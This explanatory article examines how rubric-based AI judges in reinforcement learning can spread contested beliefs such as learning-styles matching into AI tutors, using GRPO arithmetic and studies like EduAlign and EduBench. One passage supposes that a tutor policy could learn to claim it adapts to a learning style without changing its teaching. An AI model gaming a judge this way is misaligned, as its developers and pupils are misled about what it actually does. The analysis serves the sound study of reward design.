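# How AI judges and grading rubrics can carry contested folk theories into trained behavior

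## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Its developers then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. For many open-ended tasks, a second language model, called an AI judge, now scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted.

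The policy tends to learn whatever the rubric rewards. Suppose one criterion rests on a popular belief that researchers dispute, such as the idea that pupils learn better when a teacher matches their preferred "learning style". Answers based on this belief then score higher than answers that ignore it, so training shifts the policy toward them. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy ever stating the belief.

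### Grading without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. A tutor's explanation or a reply to a worried patient can't be checked this way. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on disagreement among AI judges, makes the same point about medical and scientific questions in general. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) observes that the quality of such answers depends on several things at once, so an answer can be correct but incomplete, or complete but unsafe.

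In an older approach, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, gives the judge a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model they trained on a judge's overall grade from 1 to 10. Training against an answer key is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has a single criterion with weight 1.

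In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model critiques, revises or compares answers using a fixed list of general principles, called a constitution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same object at different levels of generality. A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric applies to one prompt or one domain. Either can contain a doubtful belief, but one in a constitution could affect far more conversations.

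### From verdicts to one number

Criteria come in several kinds. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, allow yes/no criteria, graded scales and unordered categories. Training rewards often use the simplest kind, met or not met. For such criteria Mahmoud and colleagues state the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

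Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative weights, so an answer gets points for each desirable feature it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Rao and Callison-Burch instead divide by the positive weights alone and subtract penalties for faults. Under their rule, an answer that does nothing right and nothing wrong gets 0, whereas the formula above gives it credit for the faults it avoided. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and letting it combine them into a single grade. This implicit version did best in their tests, but it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed. The calculations below use the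 explicit sum.

Every term in that sum is either a weight or a verdict on the answer, and none depends on the premise of a criterion, meaning the factual claim that must be true for meeting the criterion to make an answer better. Under the grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the judge returns true or false for each criterion, with an explanation. For criteria that describe faults, the judge must decide whether the criterion is met "and not whether the response is good or not". In a separate prompt, used only to measure what the policy had absorbed, the same team told the model to stay truthful if a criterion would require falsehood. The grading prompt has no such instruction, so a judge that followed it perfectly would still award points for meeting a criterion whose premise was false.

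### Eight answers to one question

A reward does not change the policy until some rule turns it into an update. Most of the work on rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy answers the same prompt several times: 64 times in the original work, 16 times in both of the Scale AI studies. The judge scores each answer, and the training procedure converts each reward into an advantage:

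$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely a matter of how an answer compares with its peers on that prompt. A reward of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning. Among answers that all score 0.95, it counts as a failure.

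In this invented example, a student who calls herself a visual learner asks a tutoring model why dividing by one half makes a number bigger. The rubric gives 5 points for a correct explanation, 3 for addressing the student's mistake, 2 for a practice question, and 2 for "adapts to the student's learning style". All eight answers in the group earn the full ten points for the first three criteria. Two also offer a picture on the grounds that she learns visually, and the judge marks the last criterion as met for those two.

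Those two answers get 12/12 = 1.00 and the other six get 10/12 ≈ 0.83. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.072. The advantages come out at about +1.73 for the two answers that invoke the learning style and −0.58 for the other six. Six correct, complete explanations have become examples to move away from. (The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, a sensitivity that *OR Else* (2026) mentions. With the sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, they would be +1.62 and −0.54.)

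The weight of 2 has no influence on these numbers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the standard deviation for right-or-wrong marks: if *k* of *G* answers are right, it equals √(*k*(*G*−*k*))/*G*. When a single criterion separates the answers, the rewards also take just two values, a distance *d* apart, where *d* is that criterion's share of the total weight. The standard deviation is then *d* times the same expression. The distance from the mean grows in proportion to *d* as well, so *d* cancels:

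$$A_{\text{met}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{not met}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The advantages would be the same if the learning-style item were worth 1 point or 5 instead of 2, but they do depend on how many answers invoke the learning style. If only one answer in eight had done so, its advantage would have been +2.65.

The weights matter again when the answers also differ on other criteria. Suppose that earlier in training only four of the eight answers explain the division correctly, and that one of those four and one of the other four adapt to the learning style. The standard deviation is now about 0.22. Meeting the style criterion raises an answer's advantage by 0.76, while a correct explanation raises it by 1.89, in proportion to their 2 and 5 points. In the later group, where every explanation was correct, the same 2 points raised the advantage by 2.31. A minor criterion can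 therefore come to dominate the training signal because the policy already meets all the others.

Some training data look like that later group. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with eight billion parameters and examined about 32,000 groups of answers. In three quarters of the groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. In 24.5% of the groups, all the answers had the same score, almost always a high one, so those groups provided no training signal. The average spread of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training, close to the 0.072 of the constructed example. Their judge gave one overall grade, so these figures are consistent with a nearly exhausted rubric but don't show which criteria still separated the answers. Not every run gets that far. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed,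 the trained policy still satisfied less than half of the criteria that reward the presence of some content.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation while training software agents without rubrics. The agents had to complete tasks in a simulated household and earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus accounted for most of the difference in reward between attempts. Wang varied the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, but the standardized advantages showed no trend, and every run collapsed into a policy that predicted well and almost never finished a task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the baseline. According to Wang's algebra, the coefficient cancels only while the bonus dominates the spread within the group. The same condition applies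 in the tutoring example.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two answers per prompt, only the sign of the difference between their rewards is kept, so scale is lost entirely. For example, *GDPO* (2026) notes that rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. Larger groups can lose scale too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommendation models on the choices of up to 40 people and finds that an item one person named can receive the same advantage as an item all 40 named. However, the paper treats this as a worst case, and some of its runs trained well despite the division.

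Bay and Yearick compare two well-known variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the tutoring answers would get +0.125 and −0.042, and raising the learning-style item from 2 points to 5 would double both figures. A rubric's author who doubts a criterion can then weaken it by cutting its weight. DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal, so it would keep the tutoring group, whose rewards differ. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) favors dropping the division when rewards are dense and noisy, because dividing magnifies tiny differences "into values of order one", and finds that dropping it makes little difference when rewards are sparse and free of noise. A false premise differs somewhat from noise, because random grading errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, whereas a learning-styles criterion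 pushes in the same direction every time it separates two answers.

### How far the behavior could spread

The advantages give the direction of a single step. A separate calculation shows where many steps might end. Training usually includes a brake: Shan and Shao give the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the policy that maximizes this objective:

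$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The probability of each answer *y* to prompt *x* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

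Suppose the reference model invokes the learning style in 25% of its answers to the student's question, and all the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward gap is 2/12 ≈ 0.167. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the probability of each answer that invokes the style by exp(0.167/0.05) ≈ 28 relative to the others. The odds of invoking the style rise from 1:3 to about 28:3, so its share of answers rises from 25% to about 90%. The table shows the same constructed example with other weights.

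| Points for the learning-style item | Reward without it | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division | Share of answers at the optimum (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.07 / −0.02 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.83 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.13 / −0.04 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.67 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.25 / −0.08 | over 99% |

The weight does matter in this calculation, because the formula uses raw rewards. The formula describes an end point that a real run may never reach. The coefficients in published runs, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues, also can't be plugged directly into it, because GRPO weighs the penalty against standardized advantages. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, and then nothing in the objective keeps the share below 100%. Many implementations do this, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

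### What makes a folk theory contested

This arithmetic would spread a sound teaching habit as efficiently as an unsound one. The problem comes from the premise behind a criterion, and rubric writers are especially likely to miss it when that premise is a contested folk theory. A contested folk theory is an empirical belief that is popular among practitioners or the public but that research disputes or does not support. A standard example is the idea that teaching should match a pupil's learning style.

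The boundaries are easiest to see if we replace the last item of the tutoring rubric with other criteria. A criterion that rewards the statement "dividing by one half halves the number" rests on a plainly false claim, which anyone can check with a calculator. "Uses British spelling" is a harmless preference, since following it makes an answer no worse. "Leaves the choice of the next topic to the student" may be a value judgment, if its author simply thinks that students should have a say. People can reject that view, but no experiment could refute it. If the author's reason is that choice raises test scores, the same criterion rests on an empirical premise that evidence can support or undermine. The wording of a criterion does not always show which kind it is, so one has to ask why meeting it would make an answer better.

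The criterion "Adapts to the student's learning style" contains a testable claim about what helps people learn. Because it also sounds like good professional practice, it can pass a review that would catch an arithmetic error. The answers it rewards may contain no false statements. For example, a tutor that draws a pie chart for a self-described visual learner can say only true things about fractions. Someone checking that answer claim by claim will find nothing to correct, because the disputed part is the choice to match the lesson to a learning style.

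### Four routes into the reward

A contested folk theory can reach the reward through an explicit criterion, a vague criterion that the judge interprets, expert raters who believe the theory, or criteria that a model writes. These routes often combine.

A written criterion is the simplest case and the easiest to find, because the text names the theory. The theory need not be the criterion's main point. Under the grading prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues, an answer can satisfy a criterion that contains "such as" or "for example" without covering all the examples, so an answer could meet "adapts to the student, for example by matching her learning style or her level" by matching only her learning style.

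When a criterion is vague, the belief may not appear in the rubric at all. "Tailors the explanation to this student" could mean building on what she already knows or drawing pictures for a visual learner, and the judge has to choose an interpretation. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a medical example. The criterion "considers the patient's location" earns credit for an answer that only notes regional differences, although the criterion's writer wanted the model to ask where the patient lives. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited, deleted the content that the criterion required, and graded the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Correcting one mistaken award can change the sign of an answer's advantage. Their test concerns missing content, not disputed beliefs, but it shows how much of the reward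 can depend on the judge's reading of a criterion. The idea that a judge would fill the gap with a folk theory is an inference, but a plausible one wherever the theory is common in the judge's training text.

Expert raters may bring in beliefs common in their profession when they write criteria, mark answers as passing or failing, or compare pairs of answers for a reward model. In pairwise comparisons, the belief is recorded only as a pattern in their choices. Gunjal and colleagues make grounding in expert guidance the first of their four requirements for a good rubric. That is sensible for most mistakes, but it offers little protection against a mistake that the experts share. Neither does the usual way of validating a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their strongest judges with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts and found that the judges agreed with the experts about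 as well as human graders agree with one another. This comparison measures whether a judge applies a criterion as an expert would, so the two will agree even if the criterion rests on a mistaken premise that both accept.

Models now write many of the criteria, and developers have good reasons to let them. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, write the science ones, both working from reference answers. In a test on HealthBench questions, training with model-written rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, against 34.8% with human-written ones. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, so the references evidently add useful knowledge to the rubric. They could also add the assumptions of whoever wrote them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models propose criteria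 independently, then merges them in a second stage. That should help against the quirks of any one model, but probably much less against a belief that all of them learned from similar text.

In Chen and colleagues' system, the same model alternates between acting as the policy and writing the rubric. When it writes the rubric, it earns more reward the more the rubric widens the gap between two earlier answers' scores, as long as their ranking stays the same. A criterion about learning styles can widen that gap as well as any other, whether or not its premise is true.

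## Learning styles in AI tutors

If pupils learned more from a tutor who matched their learning style, rewarding an AI tutor for matching would train a useful behavior. The case against such a criterion therefore depends on evidence about pupils, which researchers have collected for decades and which is more mixed than the common label "myth" suggests.

### The crossover test

Few researchers doubt that pupils have preferences, such as charts over listening. The matching hypothesis is the further claim that people learn more when teaching fits their preferred style. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* traces this belief to people's assumption that they learn information best in the way they like to receive it. (A neuromyth is a common misconception about the brain and learning.) But liking a method is generally a poor guide to how well it works. Australian Catholic University's research summary,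 *Learning styles*, notes that rereading feels easier than practice testing but often produces less learning.

In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues called the claim the meshing hypothesis and set out what would count as evidence for it. Researchers would need to sort learners by style, randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results support the hypothesis if they cross over, meaning that different methods work best for different styles.

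It isn't enough for matched pupils to do better on average. These invented scores show why:

| Average test score | Taught with diagrams | Taught by listening |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 80 | 60 |
| Auditory learners | 72 | 70 |

With equal numbers of pupils in each cell, those whose lesson matched their style averaged 75 and the others averaged 66, so matching appears to add 9 points. But a crossover would require the auditory learners to score higher by listening, and they also did slightly better with diagrams. A teacher who gave everyone diagrams would get an average of 76 without asking about anyone's style.

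### What the studies found

Pashler and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify using learning styles in schools, according to *Dispelling the Myth*, a study of how training affects belief in neuromyths. Later reviews mostly agreed. The Australian summary relies mainly on a 2015 meta-analysis of 15 studies, which found negligible effects. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, a short 2018 review, found no overall gain from matching lessons to a preferred sense, such as sight or hearing.

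The main exception is more recent. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching instruction to learning styles helped, with an effect size of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). At that size, the average pupil in the matched group would score higher than about 62% of the unmatched group, which would be a good result for many school programs.

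However, only 26% of the learning measures showed a benefit for at least two styles, which is what a crossover requires. The rest either showed no benefit or resembled the invented table, where one method may have been better overall. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also looked at 12 studies that reported too few statistics to include, and a quarter of those pointed to a crossover. They rated the quality of the research as low. Clinton-Lisell concluded in Civil Beat's *The cost of teachers tailoring lessons to students learning styles* (2025) that the gain is too small to justify a teacher's time and a school's money.

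That last argument is weaker for an AI tutor, which can produce a chart about as easily as a paragraph. The missing crossover matters more, because if diagrams help most pupils with fractions, a tutor should offer them to most pupils, including those who call themselves auditory learners.

Hattie and O'Leary (2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses covering about 105,000 people. In studies that tested matching, the effect size was 0.04, according to the Association for Business Psychology's *From Categories to Clarity*. Studies that only correlated pupils' styles with their achievement found an average correlation of 0.24, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation in achievement. The abstract, reprinted in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), attributes the difference to correlational studies often confusing styles with strategies. A questionnaire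 might count the habit of looking for underlying principles as a style. Pupils with that habit may well get better marks, but that would not show that matching teaching to pupils' styles helps. In an interview for EducationHQ's *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback*, Hattie attributed much of the idea's revival to a change in the language its supporters use, and said that their studies had moved away from the matching claim.

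The estimates of 0.31 and 0.04 come from different pools of studies, so one does not simply refute the other. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that rates teaching methods, declines to give a figure. At its October 2025 update it had found no study that met its criteria, and it rates the security of the evidence as extremely low. Matching may still have a small benefit in some settings. But a criterion that rewards matching relies on a general rule that an answer improves when it fits the pupil's style, and the evidence does not support that rule.

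A language model asked to write such a criterion would have been trained on a more favorable literature. The 2018 review cites a finding that 89% of studies published from 2013 to 2015 viewed learning styles positively. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* reports that 91% of papers on training health professionals did. In one trial it describes, students who used a learning resource adapted to their style did significantly better than a control group. But the effect size was only 0.06, and the control group had received plain text, so the trial compared new materials with old ones and didn't test whether matching materials to students' styles helped. Models are also trained on many debunkings, so we can't predict what they would write from the balance of published papers. But that balance does suggest that asking a model to base its rubric on "the literature"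 offers little protection against the theory.

### Believing it and acting on it

In a 2012 survey by Sanne Dekker and colleagues, 93% of teachers in the UK and 96% in the Netherlands agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style. *Dispelling the Myth* found that training in education or neuroscience reduces belief in neuromyths but does not eliminate it. A developer who recruits qualified teachers to write or check a rubric should therefore expect most of them to accept the learning styles hypothesis.

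Believing in learning styles may not make anyone a worse teacher. Jarrett (2018), in *Are educational neuromyths actually harmful?*, describes a study in which Jared Horvath and colleagues at the University of Melbourne gave the 15-myth questionnaire from the earlier surveys to 50 award-winning teachers in the UK, the US and Australia. On 13 of the myths, including learning styles, the award winners were as likely to be wrong as the trainees and ordinary teachers surveyed earlier. Horvath's team concluded that no evidence connects neuromyths to worse teaching, and that the belief that they do harm might itself be a neuromyth.

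The study compares teachers' beliefs with their awards, but doesn't measure what the teachers did in class or what their pupils learned. Horvath's team also pointed out that the people who gave out the awards may have believed in learning styles too, and may even have favored teachers who used them. The awards would then work like a reward computed from a flawed rubric. If the measure of good teaching already includes the belief, comparing winners with other teachers can't show that the belief does harm.

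The reply also applies only partly to AI tutors. A teacher can agree with a statement on a questionnaire and never act on it, but a model in training is rewarded only for what appears in its answers, so a learning-styles criterion selects for acting on the belief. The harm in any one lesson is probably modest, mainly that the tutor misses the chance to do something else, such as finding out why the pupil is confused. Labels may also do harm themselves. EducationHQ mentions research in which people judged "hands-on learners" to be more skilled at PE, music and art than other pupils, based on categories with no scientific basis.

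### Twenty-five principles for a tutor

In 2024 a participant in an online course on AI alignment wrote a constitution for an AI tutor of teenagers. The project, Educational CAI (Constitutional AI), drew on theories of teaching and on guidance from UNESCO, the EU and the American and British education departments to produce 25 principles. The second commits the tutor to "current, evidence-based educational practices", and the third has it tailor answers to "individual learning styles and needs".

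The two principles conflict unless matching counts as evidence-based, and the list gives a model no rule for choosing between them. The phrase probably came from the source theories. The project's summary of multiple intelligences, the theory that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence, advises teachers to use varied approaches "to engage different learning styles". The phrase could then have been included in a principle without anyone considering it as a claim about how people learn.

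The project originally planned to train a model on the principles in both stages of Constitutional AI, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, but lacked the expertise and resources to do so. Instead, it put the principles into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and compared the model's answers with and without it. Many were similar, but the prompted answers tended to be longer and explain more, and some stressed the importance of following the principles.

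Claude then graded the prompted answers from 1 ("does not align with the principles") to 5 ("completely aligned"). The average was above 4, and some answers scored as high as 4.8. These grades suggest that a model could understand the principles and write answers that it or another model would grade as following them, which is a reasonable first check for a draft constitution.

Claude's grades reveal almost nothing about the learning-styles principle, because the instructions told Claude to give one overall grade and not to grade each principle. Suppose the overall grade were the average of 25 separate grades. An answer that got 5 on 24 principles and 1 on the other would average 4.84. A tutor could therefore get about 4.8 whether it always matched learning styles or never did. The project also reported no grades for the unprompted answers. These were often similar to the prompted ones, so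 the principles may have added little to the score.

Claude was only comparing answers with a list of principles, so even a perfect grade for every principle would not test the premise. One reader of the project proposed building one version with the learning-styles principle and one without, then comparing how satisfied users are. This would show whether pupils like being matched, and they might, since matching by definition gives them what they prefer. Finding out whether matching helps would require testing what they learned, which the same reader also suggested.

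Because no model was trained on its constitution, Educational CAI is evidence about prompts rather than trained behavior. It does show how easily a contested premise can enter a constitution alongside a demand for evidence.

### Older rubrics with the same phrase

Human graders used this language long before AI judges did. Northern Arizona University's *Lesson Plan Rubric*, written for trainee teachers, scores each part of a lesson plan from 1 to 3. For four parts (the teacher's input, modeling, guided practice and independent practice), "alternative learning styles" appears in the description of a 3 but not in the description of a 2. A trainee who plans clear explanations and good exercises but leaves out learning styles could lose up to four points.

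There is no evidence that Educational CAI borrowed from this rubric. The rubric does show that the phrase was already used as a scoring rule in the kind of text from which language models learn what a rubric looks like. Its wording is also milder than the matching hypothesis. A trainee could satisfy it by presenting an idea in several ways, which may help the whole class, without sorting pupils into types. An AI tutor talks to one pupil at a time, so a model that adopts the phrase for a tutor is more likely to take it to mean matching the lesson to that pupil's supposed learning style.

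A model may also be unable to match its teaching to a learning style. Weijers, Fidelis de Castilho and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching*, prompted GPT-4 to teach for four styles: learning by experiencing, conceptualizing, applying or creating. They ran each prompt 25 times on one sample question. When they mapped the 100 answers by meaning, the answers did not form clear groups. They then asked GPT-4 to assign each unlabeled answer to a style, and it put 79 of the 100 in "learning by applying". They planned to compare students' test results but had not yet done so.

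This result comes from a single question put to an older model, so current models may do better. But if the teaching hardly differs between styles, the clearest sign to an AI judge that an answer "adapts to the learning style" is a sentence claiming that it does. A policy could learn to add that sentence without changing how it teaches.

### Personalization in EduBench

Most of the recent rubrics for tutors include personalization as a criterion but avoid the phrase "learning styles". *EduBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is a test for educational models with nine kinds of task, such as correcting errors, generating questions and planning a student's learning. GPT-4o wrote the 18,821 test items, and an AI judge scores the answers from 1 to 10 on up to 12 criteria.

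The prompts in the paper's appendix, which generate the questions and collect the models' answers, never mention learning styles. The scoring guide comes closer in two of the five criteria it applies when a model plans a student's learning. The personalization criterion reserves the top scores for answers fitted to the student's "level/traits/needs". The other criterion, on using the details of the scenario, gives "learning preferences" as an example of what an answer should take into account.

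GPT-4o also wrote the student profiles in these tasks, after Xu and colleagues told it to "freely generate" one for a given subject and level. If it described a student as a visual learner, an answer that planned lessons around diagrams could score higher on both criteria, even though no human had written that belief into the task. A search of the released items would show how often this happens.

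Xu and colleagues compared several AI judges with one human annotator on 198 questions, each answered by five models, and chose DeepSeek V3 as their judge. Of the 12 criteria, it agreed with the annotator most on personalization, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.72. *W* runs from 0 to 1, but with two raters a value of 0.5 means that their rankings are uncorrelated. If *W* was calculated in the standard way, 0.72 corresponds to a moderate rank correlation of about 0.44. Even closer agreement would not validate the premise, since both sets of ratings could rest on it.

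Xu and colleagues also used EduBench scores to choose training data for a small model with seven billion parameters. For each kind of task, they used answers from the model that had scored best, for a total of about 17,000 examples. The small model's average personalization score, as judged by DeepSeek V3, rose from 8.95 to 9.56. The criteria affected training only by determining whose answers the small model would copy. DeepSeek R1 led on most criteria anyway, so the personalization scores probably changed few of those choices. The result shows that a model can become more "personalized" by this judge's standard, but it doesn't isolate any effect of learning styles.

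### From interviews to reward in EduAlign

In *EduAlign*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded personalization directly. They wanted a tutor that was helpful, personalized and creative, and they defined 330 scenarios, each combining a subject, a grade band and a type of task. They drew their first criteria from interviews with education experts. Each scenario had its own rubric of indicators, with descriptions and good and bad examples.

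In each round, GPT-5 wrote questions and answers for a scenario, scored every answer on every indicator from 0 to 5, and gave reasons. Averaging the indicator scores within each goal produced three scores per answer. GPT-5 then revised the prompt that generated the examples, to strengthen new answers where the old ones had been weak, and the rubric, to make its descriptions separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. If the average score of the next batch rose, the system kept the new examples and continued, for at most five rounds. Otherwise it went back to the best earlier version and stopped.

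This produced 12,390 scored examples. Song and colleagues added 15,000 weak answers from small models and trained a reward model on the whole set. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the policy's eight answers to each question. In this setup, a belief held by the experts would have to pass through the indicators, GPT-5's scores and the reward model before it reached the policy.

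The training worked by its own measure. Two groups of raters scored answers to 200 questions collected from school pupils, without knowing which model had written them. The experts were five researchers and doctoral students who work on AI in education, two for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubric. Their average ratings for personalization, out of 5, were:

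| Policy | Rater | Before training | After GRPO | After EduAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Experts | 3.60 | 4.26 | 4.32 |
| 7 billion parameters | Claude | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| 32 billion parameters | Experts | 3.76 | 4.34 | 4.52 |
| 32 billion parameters | Claude | 3.52 | 4.02 | 4.08 |

At least three quarters of each gain also appeared with ordinary GRPO, so most of the improvement seems to come from the reward rather than from EduAlign's own training algorithm. The experts' judgments showed a larger gain than Claude's, but both showed a gain in every comparison. These results are good evidence that a personalization score can change what a trained tutor writes. They do not show that pupils learn more, a question Song and colleagues leave to future work.

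EduAlign's algorithm affects how strongly personalization counts because it gives more credit for progress on goals that are further from the maximum score. Early in training, the smaller policy averaged about 3.35 for personalization and 4.06 for helpfulness. By the paper's formula, an answer one point above its group's average in personalization then earned about 1.7 times as much credit as an answer one point above average in helpfulness. The algorithm would have given the same extra weight to any mistaken idea in the personalization score.

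### An indicator that nobody can remove

The weak point of this pipeline is the instruction GPT-5 receives for improving the rubrics: "Do not add, remove, or rename indicators." GPT-5 may change only the descriptions and examples. This is sensible because a changing list would make scores from different rounds hard to compare, but it also means that an indicator with a false premise would survive every round.

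The paper doesn't print the 330 rubrics, so it is unknown whether any of them mentions learning styles. Suppose that one of the interviewed experts mentioned them, and that a scenario for seventh-grade mathematics began with an indicator called "Fit with learning style". In the first round, most answers ignore the pupil's style and score poorly on this indicator. GPT-5 reads the low scores and, as instructed, adds specific directions to the prompt that generates the examples. The next batch contains more visual explanations for visual learners. Its average score rises, so the system keeps the batch, and the reward model later learns from these answers and their high scores. GPT-5 also rewrites the bad indicator's description so that it more reliably separates answers that match the pupil's style from those that don't.

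GPT-5 could undermine the indicator without removing it, for example by redefining "learning style" as what the pupil already knows, though it isn't instructed to do this. The system rescores two fixed examples per scenario in every round and issues a warning when their scores drift. Such a correction could trigger the warning, but warnings don't determine which version the system keeps.

Comparing reward models with experts would be unlikely to catch the problem. Song and colleagues trained reward models on examples from before and after refinement, then compared the models' scores with ten experts' ratings of 500 answers. For personalization, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The model trained on refined examples was better at predicting the experts' judgments, which could include reproducing any mistaken belief they share.

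### When a pupil says "I am a visual learner"

During reinforcement learning, the reward model uses one general rubric, which the paper prints. The rubric's section on personalization contains two safeguards. If a pupil has given no information about themselves, an answer that invents characteristics gets at most 1 point out of 5, and if the pupil has given some, an answer that relies on stereotypes gets 0. A tutor should therefore lose points for announcing, unprompted, "You seem to be a visual learner", or for leaving out the algebra because visual learners supposedly can't follow it.

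Neither safeguard clearly applies when the pupil volunteers the label. The rubric tells the judge to reward answers that use the pupil's stated "preferences" appropriately. It gives 5 points to an answer closely tailored to the profile, 3 to one that misses important details, and 1 to one that largely ignores the profile. Consider four replies to the self-described visual learner who asked about dividing by one half:

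- The tutor draws a bar cut into halves and explains that it chose a picture because she is a visual learner. This uses the stated preference openly and would probably get 5.
- It draws the same bar and doesn't mention her style. The teaching is identical, but the judge has less to point to, so the score might be 4 or 5.
- It explains the division clearly in words alone. A judge could decide that it missed an important detail and give it 3.
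- It draws the bar, and adds that pictures of fractions help most people and that she needn't limit herself to one way of learning. This is the most accurate reply. Its score depends on whether the judge takes "appropriately" to include correcting a doubtful belief.

These scores are predictions from the wording, and nobody has published this test on EduAlign. The wording does leave the decisive question to the reward model, which learned its standards from GPT-5's scores. (Richter and colleagues have tested directly what AI judges do when a rubric conflicts with what they know.)

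When the answers are otherwise equal, even a small difference in score would matter, because EduAlign standardizes credit within each group, as GRPO does.

The helpfulness rubric could weaken this effect because its criteria include honesty and avoiding misinformation. If the reward model took a point off helpfulness when a tutor endorsed learning styles, the answer would gain on one goal and lose on another, and EduAlign cuts the credit for such mixed answers by up to half. This would work only if the reward model scored the endorsement as a fault, and it would not affect a tutor that matched a student's supposed style without saying anything false.

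In the closest published example, a ninth-grade girl who describes herself as introverted and fond of thinking independently asks about physics simulations. The untrained model's advice includes sharing her findings with classmates. The trained model's reply includes advice to calculate the expected result on paper and test hypotheses in the software, and a reassurance that "being introverted does not prevent deep thinking". This is encouraging because the reply acknowledges what she said about herself without basing the lesson on a theory of introverted learners. However, Song and colleagues chose the example partly for its high ratings, so it is weak evidence of how the trained tutor usually behaves.

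### Rubrics built on knowledge and on cases

A rubric that asks for adaptation can also specify what the tutor should adapt to. In *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assess whether an answer suits the learner's current knowledge, attitude to mathematics and confidence, and whether its scope and difficulty are right. They built six learner profiles from the statistics of an international mathematics test and collected 600 answers from five models.

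A pupil's statement that "I am a visual learner" would not by itself raise the tutor's score under such a rubric. The judge would check whether the explanation of division starts from what this pupil already understands. The premise that teaching works better when it builds on existing knowledge has more support than the premise that it works better when matched to a learning style. Gao and colleagues cite several studies that favor adaptive teaching over the same lesson for everyone. Building on existing knowledge is also easier to check in a particular conversation, because a pupil's arithmetic mistakes show what she doesn't know but not whether she is a visual learner.

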